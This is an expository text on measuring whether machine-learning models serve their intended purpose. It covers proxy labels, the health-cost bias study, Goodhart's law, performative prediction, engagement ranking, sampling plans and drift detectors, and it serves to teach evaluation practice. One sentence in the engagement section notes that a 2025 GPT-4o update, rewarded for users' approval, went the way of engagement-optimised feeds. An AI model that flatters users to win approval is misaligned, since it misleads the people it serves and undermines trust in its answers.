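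The first criterion would also catch the change that none of the drift tests could detect, in which the number of customers in danger doubles but their complaints look like everyone else's. If that number rose from 400 to 800 a month, and the model had only just met the 2% threshold before, customers in danger would make up about 6% of the ordinary queue, and the next round of calls would show the increase.

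### Existing documents and tools

A *model card* is a short document that accompanies a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed the idea, partly to help practitioners track how well a model performs over time in its intended uses. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists nine sections in the proposal. One of them, Intended Use, covers the main uses and users, and out-of-scope uses that are easily confused with the intended ones. The complaints company could include in this section its ban on closing complaints.

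However, *Building Trust* (2024) points out that this section covers who will use a model and for what, but not how they should use it. In *MLTEing Models*, Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues (2023) add that model cards document the model but not the requirements it must meet. A manager might therefore read on a card that a model is 91% accurate and have no way of knowing whether that is enough.

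The machine-readable descriptors that Lewis and colleagues proposed after their interviews would let software do some of the checking. Each descriptor is a file of facts about one part of the system, such as the training data or the operating environment, and software can detect mismatches by running logical tests on those facts. For example, the complaints company's training data might include complaints of up to 6,000 characters, while its new web form allows only 500. A program could compare the two limits and raise an alarm before the form cut off any complaints. Lewis and colleagues also sketch a tool that compares the distributions of training data and live data while the system runs.

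Software needs to repeat these comparisons because the parts of a system change independently and at different rates, as Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt (2019) observed in *Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems*. The descriptors should also include business goals and success criteria, but people still have to check whether these make sense together, because a program that compares character limits can't judge whether escalation is a good proxy for danger.

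MLTE, a later tool that researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build, makes this conversation part of the process. Model developers and the people who will rely on the model negotiate and record its requirements. The developers then write test cases, each with a metric, a way of measuring it and a condition for passing. They can rerun these tests when the model changes.

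MLTE's *Negotiation Card* has a metric and baseline for every goal. If a team can't measure a goal directly, it must choose a proxy and justify it. At the complaints company, someone would have had to write down why escalation predicts danger. The card also has separate fields for the risks of false positives and false negatives, but none for excluded uses, the next review date or who may change the goals.

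A team can also fill in the whole card and still choose a poor test. In the card's example, the goal is to identify recordings of a particular person's voice, and the metric is accuracy above 90%. If that person speaks in only 5% of the recordings, a model that never flags anything is 95% accurate. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents a method meant to start before MLTE, while people are still setting the objectives.

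MLTE now also includes a checklist of 30 qualities that teams might test, such as reliability and fairness. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), by the checklist's developers, reports what 22 practitioners said they test or should test. Of their 128 answers, 24 concerned predictive quality, mostly accuracy, and only two mentioned drift. One respondent complained that data collection and testing don't account for changes in the problem a model is meant to solve. The sample was small and invited, but the answers fit the earlier interviews, in which teams tested the model and left the outcome to someone else.

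### Published specifications for language models

Some language model developers publish specifications of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Because the text is public, outsiders can also test models against it.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which has 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of its Model Spec. In one, a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three to choose from. A reply passes only if it is a single haiku. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the specification, the conversation and a short marking guide, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

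GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The last two differ by only about 12 conversations, which could easily be chance. Guo and Wolfe warn against relying too much on the absolute scores, because the scoring gives no extra weight to important clauses or common situations. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader and may have scored its own answers too high. The researchers checked the marking guides against human judgements of sample replies, which helps, but the grader is also a measuring instrument. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models as graders.

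*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies with a separate set of prompts. Anthropic's models followed the specifications most closely, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's document. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's because the documents and tests differ.

A specification can also change between two tests. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's specification and its models change on separate schedules, and that outsiders don't know which version the company used to train a given model. Suppose a model scores 88% on the March specification, and its successor scores 84% on the June one. Before attributing the drop to the new model, a tester should run the old model on the June specification. If the old model scores 83%, the stricter specification probably explains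 the drop.

The complaints company could use these results to choose a language model for drafting replies. It would still need its own criteria, because it can answer the wrong people first even if the model follows every clause of OpenAI's specification.

### When people disagree about the purpose

Vague wording may be the only way to get the legal director and the director of customer care to fund the same project. A precise definition of danger might leave out a kind of harm nobody thought of, and staff may concentrate on whatever the criteria measure. Jacobs and Wallach cite schools where teachers "teach to the test" because the results affect their jobs.

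Some research traditions require one agreed meaning before anyone measures a construct. Jacobs and Wallach think this is often impractical, and instead ask people to state which meaning they are using. One of their examples is COMPAS, which scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that among defendants labelled high-risk, Black and white people were equally likely to reoffend. Researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS can't be fair in both senses when the two groups' reoffending rates differ. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, because mathematics can't settle that question.

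The directors also have to choose, but they can write a compromise into the statement. They might reserve 700 fast-track places for customers in danger and 300 for those likely to sue, with separate criteria for each. If legal cases later take up 500 places, everyone can see that the model's use has moved away from the agreement.

Writing rules down also makes it easier to find contradictions between them. Xie and colleagues used a language model to search 405 rules in OpenAI's specification for pairs that no reply could satisfy together. The search found 13 possible conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five. In one case, a user asks for comments to be added to a program that contains a syntax error and for only the code to be returned. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, while another requires code that runs.

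A company also needs to keep every version of its statement, with the date, the reason for each change and the name of the person who approved it. Suppose the ordinary-queue calls show that 3.1% of customers are in danger, and two weeks later the director raises the threshold from 2% to 3.5%. The next quarter's result is also 3.1%, so the model passes. A new manager with only the current statement would see nothing wrong, but one who also had the old version could see that the director raised the threshold just after the model failed, and could ask why.

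## Comparing what the model optimises with the outcome it is meant to serve

The complaints company trains its model on escalations, but the model's purpose concerns customers in danger. To see how much the two differ, the company can compare what happened to customers whose complaints received the same score, and who therefore got the same treatment. If one group of these customers was in much more danger than another, the score is partly measuring something other than danger.

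Let R be the score, H a measure of the outcome, G a group of people and t a period of time. The test compares this average across groups and periods:

E[H | R = r, G = g, t]

The measure is the average outcome among people in group g who received score r in period t. A difference between groups at launch suggests a mismatch from the start between what the model optimises and the outcome it is meant to serve. If one group's average changes between periods, a mismatch may have appeared or grown, and the company has to find out why.

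The company should repeat the test with several measures of the outcome, because any one measure could share a flaw with the target. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes this point about criminal risk scores. A conclusion that holds for both re-arrest and failure to appear in court has better support than one that holds for re-arrest alone. Researchers can also check whether the conclusion holds under different plausible assumptions about how the proxy relates to the outcome.

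### Health costs and health needs

The best-known use of this test is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the study behind Jacobs and Wallach's example of healthcare models that choose patients for extra support. The study examined one of the most widely used of these models. Health systems used the model to fill the limited places in a programme that offered help such as a team of dedicated nurses.

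The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. It did not use race as an input. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. Outsiders rarely see a commercial model's inputs, target and scores together with what later happened to people. With these data, the researchers could compare the costs and health of Black and white patients who had the same score.

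| Measure | Patients compared | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year | Median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year | Top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Measured against its target, the algorithm worked about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

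The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several likely reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, less trust in doctors and worse treatment from doctors.

The programme could have distorted the comparison by quickly making high-scoring patients healthier, because their later health would then have been a poor measure of what they had needed. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

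They also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is a better measure of the gap than of what a new model could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model would have to predict.

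### Changing the label

To test the effect of changing the target, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the label they predicted. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
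|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, although the inputs and training method stayed the same. A manager could have defended any of the three labels as a sensible measure of who needs help.

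Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A prototype using a new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study didn't measure whether anyone's health improved.

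The study does not name the manufacturer, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as UnitedHealth Group. New York regulators told the company to stop using the algorithm or show that there was no problem, and UnitedHealth defended the product.

Cost was a reasonable label in one respect, because the programme was partly meant to save money. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure, because patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. Using either label assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from extra help. Testing that would take an experiment in which some eligible patients don't get the programme.

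### What later researchers made of it

The finding that cost is a poor proxy for need has held up well, even among critics of similar research. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) reviews seven disputed algorithms and rejects many of the usual complaints about them. In its lung cancer example, 62% of white people have a risk above the recommended screening threshold of 2%. Screening every group at that rate would mean inviting Asian and Hispanic people with a risk of only 1.2%, while turning away Black people with a risk of 2.5%. Unequal selection rates are therefore weak evidence of a fault. But the review accepts the finding about cost, because it rests on comparing the health of people with the same score.

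A team that can't change the label may be able to reduce the damage by removing inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital data. One had 150 inputs, and the other had 128 because it left out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

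The extra information made the larger model worse at the real task because some inputs that help predict the proxy are related to the outcome in the opposite direction. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer crimes, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, dropping an input improves predictions of the true outcome if the input's relations to the proxy and to the outcome have opposite signs when the other inputs are held fixed. Applying this rule requires knowing or assuming something about the outcome, which usually nobody has measured.

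A team may not need a huge dataset to compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* re-examined the same three labels using a tool called AEquity and a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black, and identified the least biased one.

Writing a model's purpose literally into its training can make the model serve that purpose less well, as Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained models to detect pneumonia on X-rays, on the assumption that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Building that weight into training gave worse results, even by the weighted measure, than training without it and adjusting the predictions afterwards. The heavy weight pushes nearly every prediction towards pneumonia, so learning to tell the X-rays apart does less to reduce the training error. An auditor therefore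 has to look at the model's results, because a training formula that differs from the written purpose isn't enough to show that the model serves that purpose badly.

### The Algorithmic Bias Playbook

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, turned the method into a procedure for organisations.

1. List every algorithm in use or in development, and make a senior person responsible for the list.
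2. Screen each one by comparing its "actual target", which it predicts, with its "ideal target", which it should be predicting.
3. Retrain a biased algorithm on a label closer to the ideal target. If that is impossible, collect better data, and if that fails too, suspend the algorithm.
4. Set up a permanent team, a safe way for staff to report concerns, standards for documentation and regular audits.

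The second step can begin with asking what the algorithm predicts, though the first answer may be vague. In the *Playbook*'s example, a team leader calls an algorithm a "risk engine" and, when asked what it predicts, answers "risk". Only the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts cost. The auditor then asks which decision the algorithm supports and works out the ideal target from the answer.

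Next, the auditor plots the average of the ideal target against the score, which is divided into bands such as tenths, with a separate line for each group and error bars where possible. If the lines lie apart, people with the same score but from different groups have different needs on average. The auditor can also run a statistical test for this difference at the score where the decision changes, and then redraw the chart with other measures of the outcome.

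The complaints company could chart the share of customers in danger at each model score, with one line for people writing in their first language and another for everyone else. If 3% of the first group scoring just below the fast-track cut-off were in danger, compared with 9% of the second, people in the second group would need to be in more danger to get the same help.

Obermeyer and colleagues also explain that the measure should suit the decision. In an emergency department, a first assessment is quick, but missing a critical case can be fatal, so their hospital partner cared most about missed cases. Doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would never want to miss, and the team translated the list into diagnoses and test results. The existing triage index identified these conditions more often in white patients than in Black patients.

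However, if the complaints model misses quiet customers equally often in every group, all the lines will overlap, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. The company also needs to check how high the lines are against the limits in its written purpose.

### How optimisation widens the gap

The hospital study found a mismatch in a fixed algorithm, but a mismatch can also grow as engineers improve a model. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law much as the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern did: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

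*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a complaint's score is its true danger plus an unrelated error, and both follow the same bell curve. A complaint that scores three points above average can then be expected to be only 1.5 points above average in danger, because picking high scores also picks large errors. Picking by score still finds more danger than picking at random, so this variant does no harm by itself, though the complaints picked will tend to be less dangerous than their scores suggest.

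In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for unusual ones. For example, customers who ring three times may be in more danger than those who ring once, while those who ring forty times are mostly arguing about a refund. A model that ranks complaints puts these extreme cases at the top.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without affecting the outcome. If managers order supervisors to escalate more complaints, escalations rise but nobody is safer. In *adversarial* Goodhart, people exploit the measure, as when a claims firm advises all its clients to mention a lawyer.

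Repeated retraining makes these problems worse. Suppose the engineers build ten versions of the complaints model every quarter and keep the one that best predicts escalations. A version can predict escalations by detecting danger or by detecting legal threats. If legal threats are easier to detect, the versions the engineers keep will tend to concentrate on them.

One defence is to judge the model by measures that engineers didn't use to build it. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes breaking an objective into many requirements, each with its own measure, set of situations and acceptable threshold. Engineers train the model on some requirements and test it on others. Once the model meets a threshold, further improvement on that measure doesn't count, so a self-driving car can't make up for hitting rare hazards by imitating ordinary driving more closely.

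Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score the violation of each requirement from 0 to 1. Their simplest guarantee requires about 3,500 independently drawn requirements to estimate the gap in violation between training and new requirements to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The complaints company has five acceptance criteria, far too few for this guarantee, but it can still use the idea by keeping the results of its customer calls from the engineers who choose between versions.

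### When a model changes the data used to judge it

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical radiotherapy model that caused the deaths that made it look accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines such effects generally. In its example, a lender predicts that someone is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

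Let θ stand for the model and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when people use it. Ordinary training assumes that this distribution stays the same whichever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues instead define the *performative risk*, which is the model's average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if engineers who retrain on the data it produces get the same model back. Formally, θₛ is the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] when Z comes from D(θₛ).

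Suppose supervisors would escalate half of all complaints about frozen accounts if nobody helped the customers early. A higher prediction brings faster help, so the share they actually escalate is 0.5 − 0.4θ, where θ is the predicted share. When the model predicts 50%, the actual share falls to 30%. The engineers retrain the model and it predicts 30%, so help slows down and the actual share rises to 38%. After a few more rounds of retraining, the predicted and actual shares both settle at about 36%.

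At that point, the model passes any test that compares its predictions with events. But half of these customers would still have needed a supervisor if they hadn't received early help, and retraining has lowered their priority because that help worked. A stable match between the model and its target therefore doesn't show that the model is serving its purpose.

Retraining converges here because each round shrinks the gap to 40% of its previous size. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function has a suitable shape. Minimising the performative risk directly is also flawed, because a model can reduce its errors by making people easier to predict. In this example, a prediction of 39% has a slightly lower average squared error than the stable 36%, even though supervisors would then escalate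 only 34%.

### Ranking by engagement

These feedback effects matter a great deal when a model decides what people see. Social media companies often rank posts by *engagement*, meaning clicks, comments and other reactions, because they can measure it within seconds. They need much longer to find out whether people are glad they used the service.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive reading. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. To optimise for such interactions, the company needed to measure them with a number. Hagey and Horwitz, citing internal documents, reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that it gave a like one point, a reshare without text five and a significant comment 30. An angry argument of 20 significant comments would therefore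 score 600 points, three times as much as a photograph with 200 likes.

According to the same report, Facebook's researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political and news content. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing long before the company existed. The documents are good evidence that staff saw a mismatch between the points and the stated purpose, but much weaker evidence of how much the change affected society.

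*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a similar problem at an unnamed service. A ranking system was meant to show people relevant, useful content, but its engineers trained it on engagement. Clicks rose and the usual accuracy measure stayed steady, while retention (the share of users who keep coming back) and the quality of visits fell. The system showed more sensational and repetitive items, people clicked on them, and the next round of training reinforced the pattern.

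Nobody found the problem for several weeks. Staff noticed the dip in retention, reviewed the mix of content and found that the most-clicked items were not the most valuable in the long term. Different teams owned the click and retention figures and checked them on different schedules.

This is one practitioner's account, without figures from the service, so outsiders can't check how far retention fell or what else might have caused the fall. Pandey suggests watching for a narrowing range of outputs as an early warning. In a simulation, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the number of content categories shrank from 20 to 3. This shows that accuracy can stay steady while variety falls, but the simulation didn't include retention, so it doesn't show whether variety would have predicted the fall in retention.

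Language models can go the same way when developers reward them for users' approval, as OpenAI did in a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Holdout groups and long-term outcomes

Retention can fall because of a rival service or a school holiday, so a company needs to know what would have happened without the new ranking model. To estimate this, it can keep a randomly chosen *holdout group* of users on the old model for months while everyone else gets the new one. Outside events affect both groups, so a lasting difference in retention between them probably comes from the model.

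The outcome has to take time to appear, such as whether people still use the service after 90 days or whether they say in a survey that it was worth their time. Detecting changes in such outcomes usually takes large groups. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in retention from 80% to 79.5% requires about 100,000 people in each group, which a large platform can easily manage but most companies can't.

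Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, in which some users saw posts in chronological order for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. A company that measured only one of these outcomes could have reached a different conclusion about its ranking depending on which one it chose.

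A holdout comparison can also understate the full effect when people affect one another. Users on the old feed still read posts by people who have learned to write for the new one.

Withholding the model is harder to justify for the complaints company, because customers who get no help from it may come to harm. The company can instead run the old model silently beside the new one. Suppose each model picks its top 1,000 complaints and 700 appear on both lists. The lists differ only in the 300 complaints that each model picks alone, so reviewers can take a random sample from each set of 300 and judge which customers would have been in danger if they had waited. If 110 of the old model's 300 would have been in danger, but only 30 of the new model's, reviewing about 36 complaints from each set would probably reveal the problem. However, this comparison can't detect customers whom both models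 miss, which may happen if the world has changed.

### Cases the model passed over

Organisations usually learn most about the cases their models select. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the people it rejected would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if somebody recorded it and 0 otherwise. A zero in the data can mean that the outcome didn't happen or that nobody recorded it.

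The *Playbook* describes a health organisation that wanted to find diabetic patients with high blood sugar. The organisation trained its model only on people with test results, used it to predict the blood sugar of everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest predictions. The usual approach would have treated untested people as if their blood sugar were low, although some had never had a test because they couldn't get to a doctor. In early results, the people the organisation identified were disproportionately patients of colour and residents of poorer areas.

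Sending kits only to people with high predictions finds patients efficiently, but it can't show whom the new model misses. Finding that out requires checking a random sample of the people who weren't sent kits.

### The complaints model a year later

Suppose the company decides, based on its first calls, to train supervisors to look for danger. The supervisors now escalate about 900 complaints a month, including fast-track complaints that they would have escalated without the early help. The engineers build a new model on these better labels and keep improving it for a year.

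| Each month | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-track complaints that supervisors escalate | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Customers in danger whom the fast track reaches | 300 of 400 | 220 of 400 |
| Customers in danger in the ordinary queue | 100 of 9,000 (1.1%) | 180 of 9,000 (2.0%) |

The engineers can truthfully report that precision, the share of selected complaints that supervisors escalate, has risen by ten percentage points, but each month 80 more customers in danger wait three weeks. The model still meets the company's two acceptance criteria, that at most 2% of complaints in the ordinary queue involve danger and at least 20% of those in the fast track do. The fast-track figure is now 22%. Meeting the thresholds can therefore hide a decline, so the company has to compare results with the baseline at launch as well.

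It can also track how closely the proxy follows the outcome, especially among the complaints with the highest scores. At launch, 240 of the 600 escalated fast-track complaints came from customers in danger (40%), compared with 60 of the other 400 (15%). A year later, the figures were 165 of 700 (24%) and 55 of 300 (18%). The correlation between escalation and danger in the fast track had fallen from 0.27 to 0.06, making escalation a very weak indicator of danger.

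A correlation across all complaints would look stronger. If 20 of the 200 escalated complaints in the ordinary queue also came from customers in danger, it would still be 0.27. Most complaints are neither escalated nor from customers in danger, and these easy cases raise the correlation.

Reviewing about 470 fast-track cases in each period would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 30% to 22% in the share of fast-tracked customers who are in danger. But the same fall would occur if fewer customers were in danger overall. If there were 293 such customers, a model that still reached three-quarters of them would find 220. The company has to review cases in the ordinary queue to tell whether the model is missing a larger share of customers in danger or there are fewer of them to find.

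Danger is rare there, so the sample has to be much larger. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size, the number of complaints to review in each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 100/9,000 and p₂ = 180/9,000, the formula gives a sample size of 7.85 × 0.0306 / 0.000079, or about 3,040. Reviewers would expect to find 34 customers in danger in the first sample and 61 in the second. The 900 calls the company planned for each quarter would detect the change only about one time in three.

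The calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly judged 1% of safe customers to be in danger, the two rates would appear to be 2.1% and 3.0%, and the company would need about 5,000 reviews per period. When the outcome is this rare, a clear definition and a second opinion on positive cases can save more work than they add.

### Reviewing fewer complaints

The company can use a smaller sample if it samples more heavily where danger is more likely, which statisticians call *stratified sampling*. Staff divide the ordinary queue into two groups using signs that don't depend on the model's score, such as a mention of rent or medicine, or a note on the account that the customer is vulnerable. Suppose a tenth of the queue shows these signs, and that tenth contains 80% of the customers in danger.

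| Group | Complaints | In danger at launch | In danger a year later | Reviews per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has warning signs | 900 | 80 (8.9%) | 144 (16%) | 560 |
| No warning signs | 8,100 | 20 (0.25%) | 36 (0.44%) | 900 |

The most efficient plan allocates reviews to each group in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's rate of danger. Here, about 38% of the reviews come from the small group. This plan needs 1,460 reviews in total, compared with 3,040 for a simple random sample. If a call takes 15 minutes, the work falls from 760 hours per period to 365.

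The company must then weight the results by each group's share of the queue. Suppose that a year after launch, reviewers find 90 customers in danger among the 560 and 4 among the 900. The estimate for the whole queue is 0.1 × 90/560 + 0.9 × 4/900, or 2.0%. Dividing all 94 by 1,460 would give 6.4%, which is far too high because the reviewers deliberately oversampled the group where danger was more common.

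The saving depends on how well the warning signs identify customers in danger. Each customer in danger whom reviewers find in the large group represents nine complaints, so finding two more would raise the estimate from 2.0% to 2.2%. The large group is still worth reviewing, even though 900 calls turn up only about four of these customers, because it is where the company would find people whose kind of trouble nobody had thought to include in the list of signs.

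## Detecting changes in the data and in accuracy

The company's calls to customers take hundreds of hours, and it makes them only once a quarter. Between rounds of calls, it has other data it can check with almost no effort: the complaints themselves, the model's scores and, after 30 days, the record of which complaints supervisors escalated. Drift detectors are statistical methods for finding changes in data like these.

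| Detector | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | The share of cases in each band, for two periods | A number from zero upwards |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | One numerical input or score, for two periods | The widest gap between two curves, and a p-value |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Many inputs at once, for two periods | A distance, and a p-value |
| Domain classifier | Many inputs at once, each case marked old or new | How well a model can tell old from new |
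| DDM | Whether each prediction was right, in order | A warning, then an alarm |
| ADWIN | A sequence of numbers, such as errors | An alarm, and a new starting point |

### Comparing score bands

Banks have to wait up to a year to learn whether a new borrower will default. Meanwhile they check whether today's applicants resemble the people whose records they used to build the model. The population stability index (PSI) is the most widely used measure for this, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Its formula is:

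PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of cases in band j in the baseline period, and Pⱼ is the share now. Suppose the complaints company divides its scores into three bands.

| Score band | Baseline | This month | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |

The total is about 0.063. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one, so the company would not raise an alarm.

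A chi-squared test on the same figures gives a very different impression. It compares the observed count O in each cell with the count E expected if both months had the same distribution, and adds up (O − E)²/E over all cells. With 10,000 complaints in each month, the expected counts for each month are 4,500, 3,000 and 2,500, and the total is about 311. With two degrees of freedom, chance alone would produce a value above 6 about one time in twenty, and a value of 311 or more less than once in 10⁶⁷ tries.

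The two methods give consistent measures of the size of the shift. Multiplying the index by 5,000, half the number of complaints in a month, gives 314, which is almost the chi-squared value. Unlike the index, the chi-squared value grows with the number of complaints. If the company had 100 complaints in each month, the same percentages would give an index of 0.063 again but a chi-squared value of 3.1, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

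The company can use the test to judge whether chance could explain the shift and the index to measure its size, but it can't use either to judge whether the shift matters. This shift matters because the high band has grown from 2,000 complaints to 3,000 while the fast-track team can still take only 1,000, so the share of high-scoring complaints that get priority has fallen from half to a third. The company would do better to base its threshold on how a change would affect its customers than to use the banks' threshold of 0.1.

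Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a measure that suits this approach. It compares the largest relative change in any band with a limit the business has chosen. Here the high band has grown by 50%, which would have triggered an alert at a limit of 25%. They also propose a weighted average of effect sizes and suggest a limit of 0.1. For the complaints the average is 0.15, which is over that limit, although the other rule of thumb that uses 0.1 does not flag the same shift.

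The index is also unreliable in small samples. When m new cases in k bands are compared with a fixed baseline, chance alone gives an average value of roughly (k − 1)/m, which is 0.18 for ten bands and 50 cases. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without any drift, using a public dataset about people's incomes and an alarm threshold of 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases, on 12 with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on almost none with 250 or more. The index is infinite if a band is empty in one period and occupied in the other.

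An alarm also doesn't identify what caused the change. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a credit model that counts recent enquiries about a customer. If a new lender enters the market and looks everybody up, every customer gains an enquiry and appears riskier. The index would rise just as it would if riskier people had started applying.

### Comparing single inputs, or many at once

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test doesn't require bands. It takes one number, such as the score or the length of a complaint, and draws a curve for each period showing the share of cases at or below each value. The result is the widest vertical gap between the curves:

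D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 50% of complaints scored below 0.2 at launch, 40% do now, and the gap is no wider at any other score, the KS statistic D is 0.10. With 10,000 complaints in each month, a gap of about 0.02 is significant at the 5% level, so the KS test, like the chi-squared test, can flag unimportant changes when samples are large. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, but few bankers would act on such a change.

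The KS test needs values with a natural order, which rules out inputs such as whether a complaint came by email or letter. It also handles only one input at a time. Suppose there are equal numbers of new and older customers, and new customers complain about fees while older customers complain about frozen accounts. If the two groups then swap topics, the mix of customers and the mix of topics both stay the same, so separate tests on each would not detect the change.

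*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares many inputs together. It uses a function k, called a kernel, that gives any two cases a similarity between 0 and 1:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, two complaints from different months are as similar on average as two from the same month, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.40 within each month and 0.38 between months, the result is 0.04. To check whether chance could explain that result, software shuffles the complaints between the months many times and counts how often shuffling gives a result at least as large.

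Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, note that MMD becomes slow with large datasets and loses power as the number of inputs grows. Comparing two months with 10,000 complaints each involves 100 million pairs between the months, plus the pairs within each month. The choice of kernel also matters. When Singh changed only people's ages, by up to 20 years, MMD with its default settings almost never raised an alarm, probably because changing one input out of 14 has little effect on the overall similarity.

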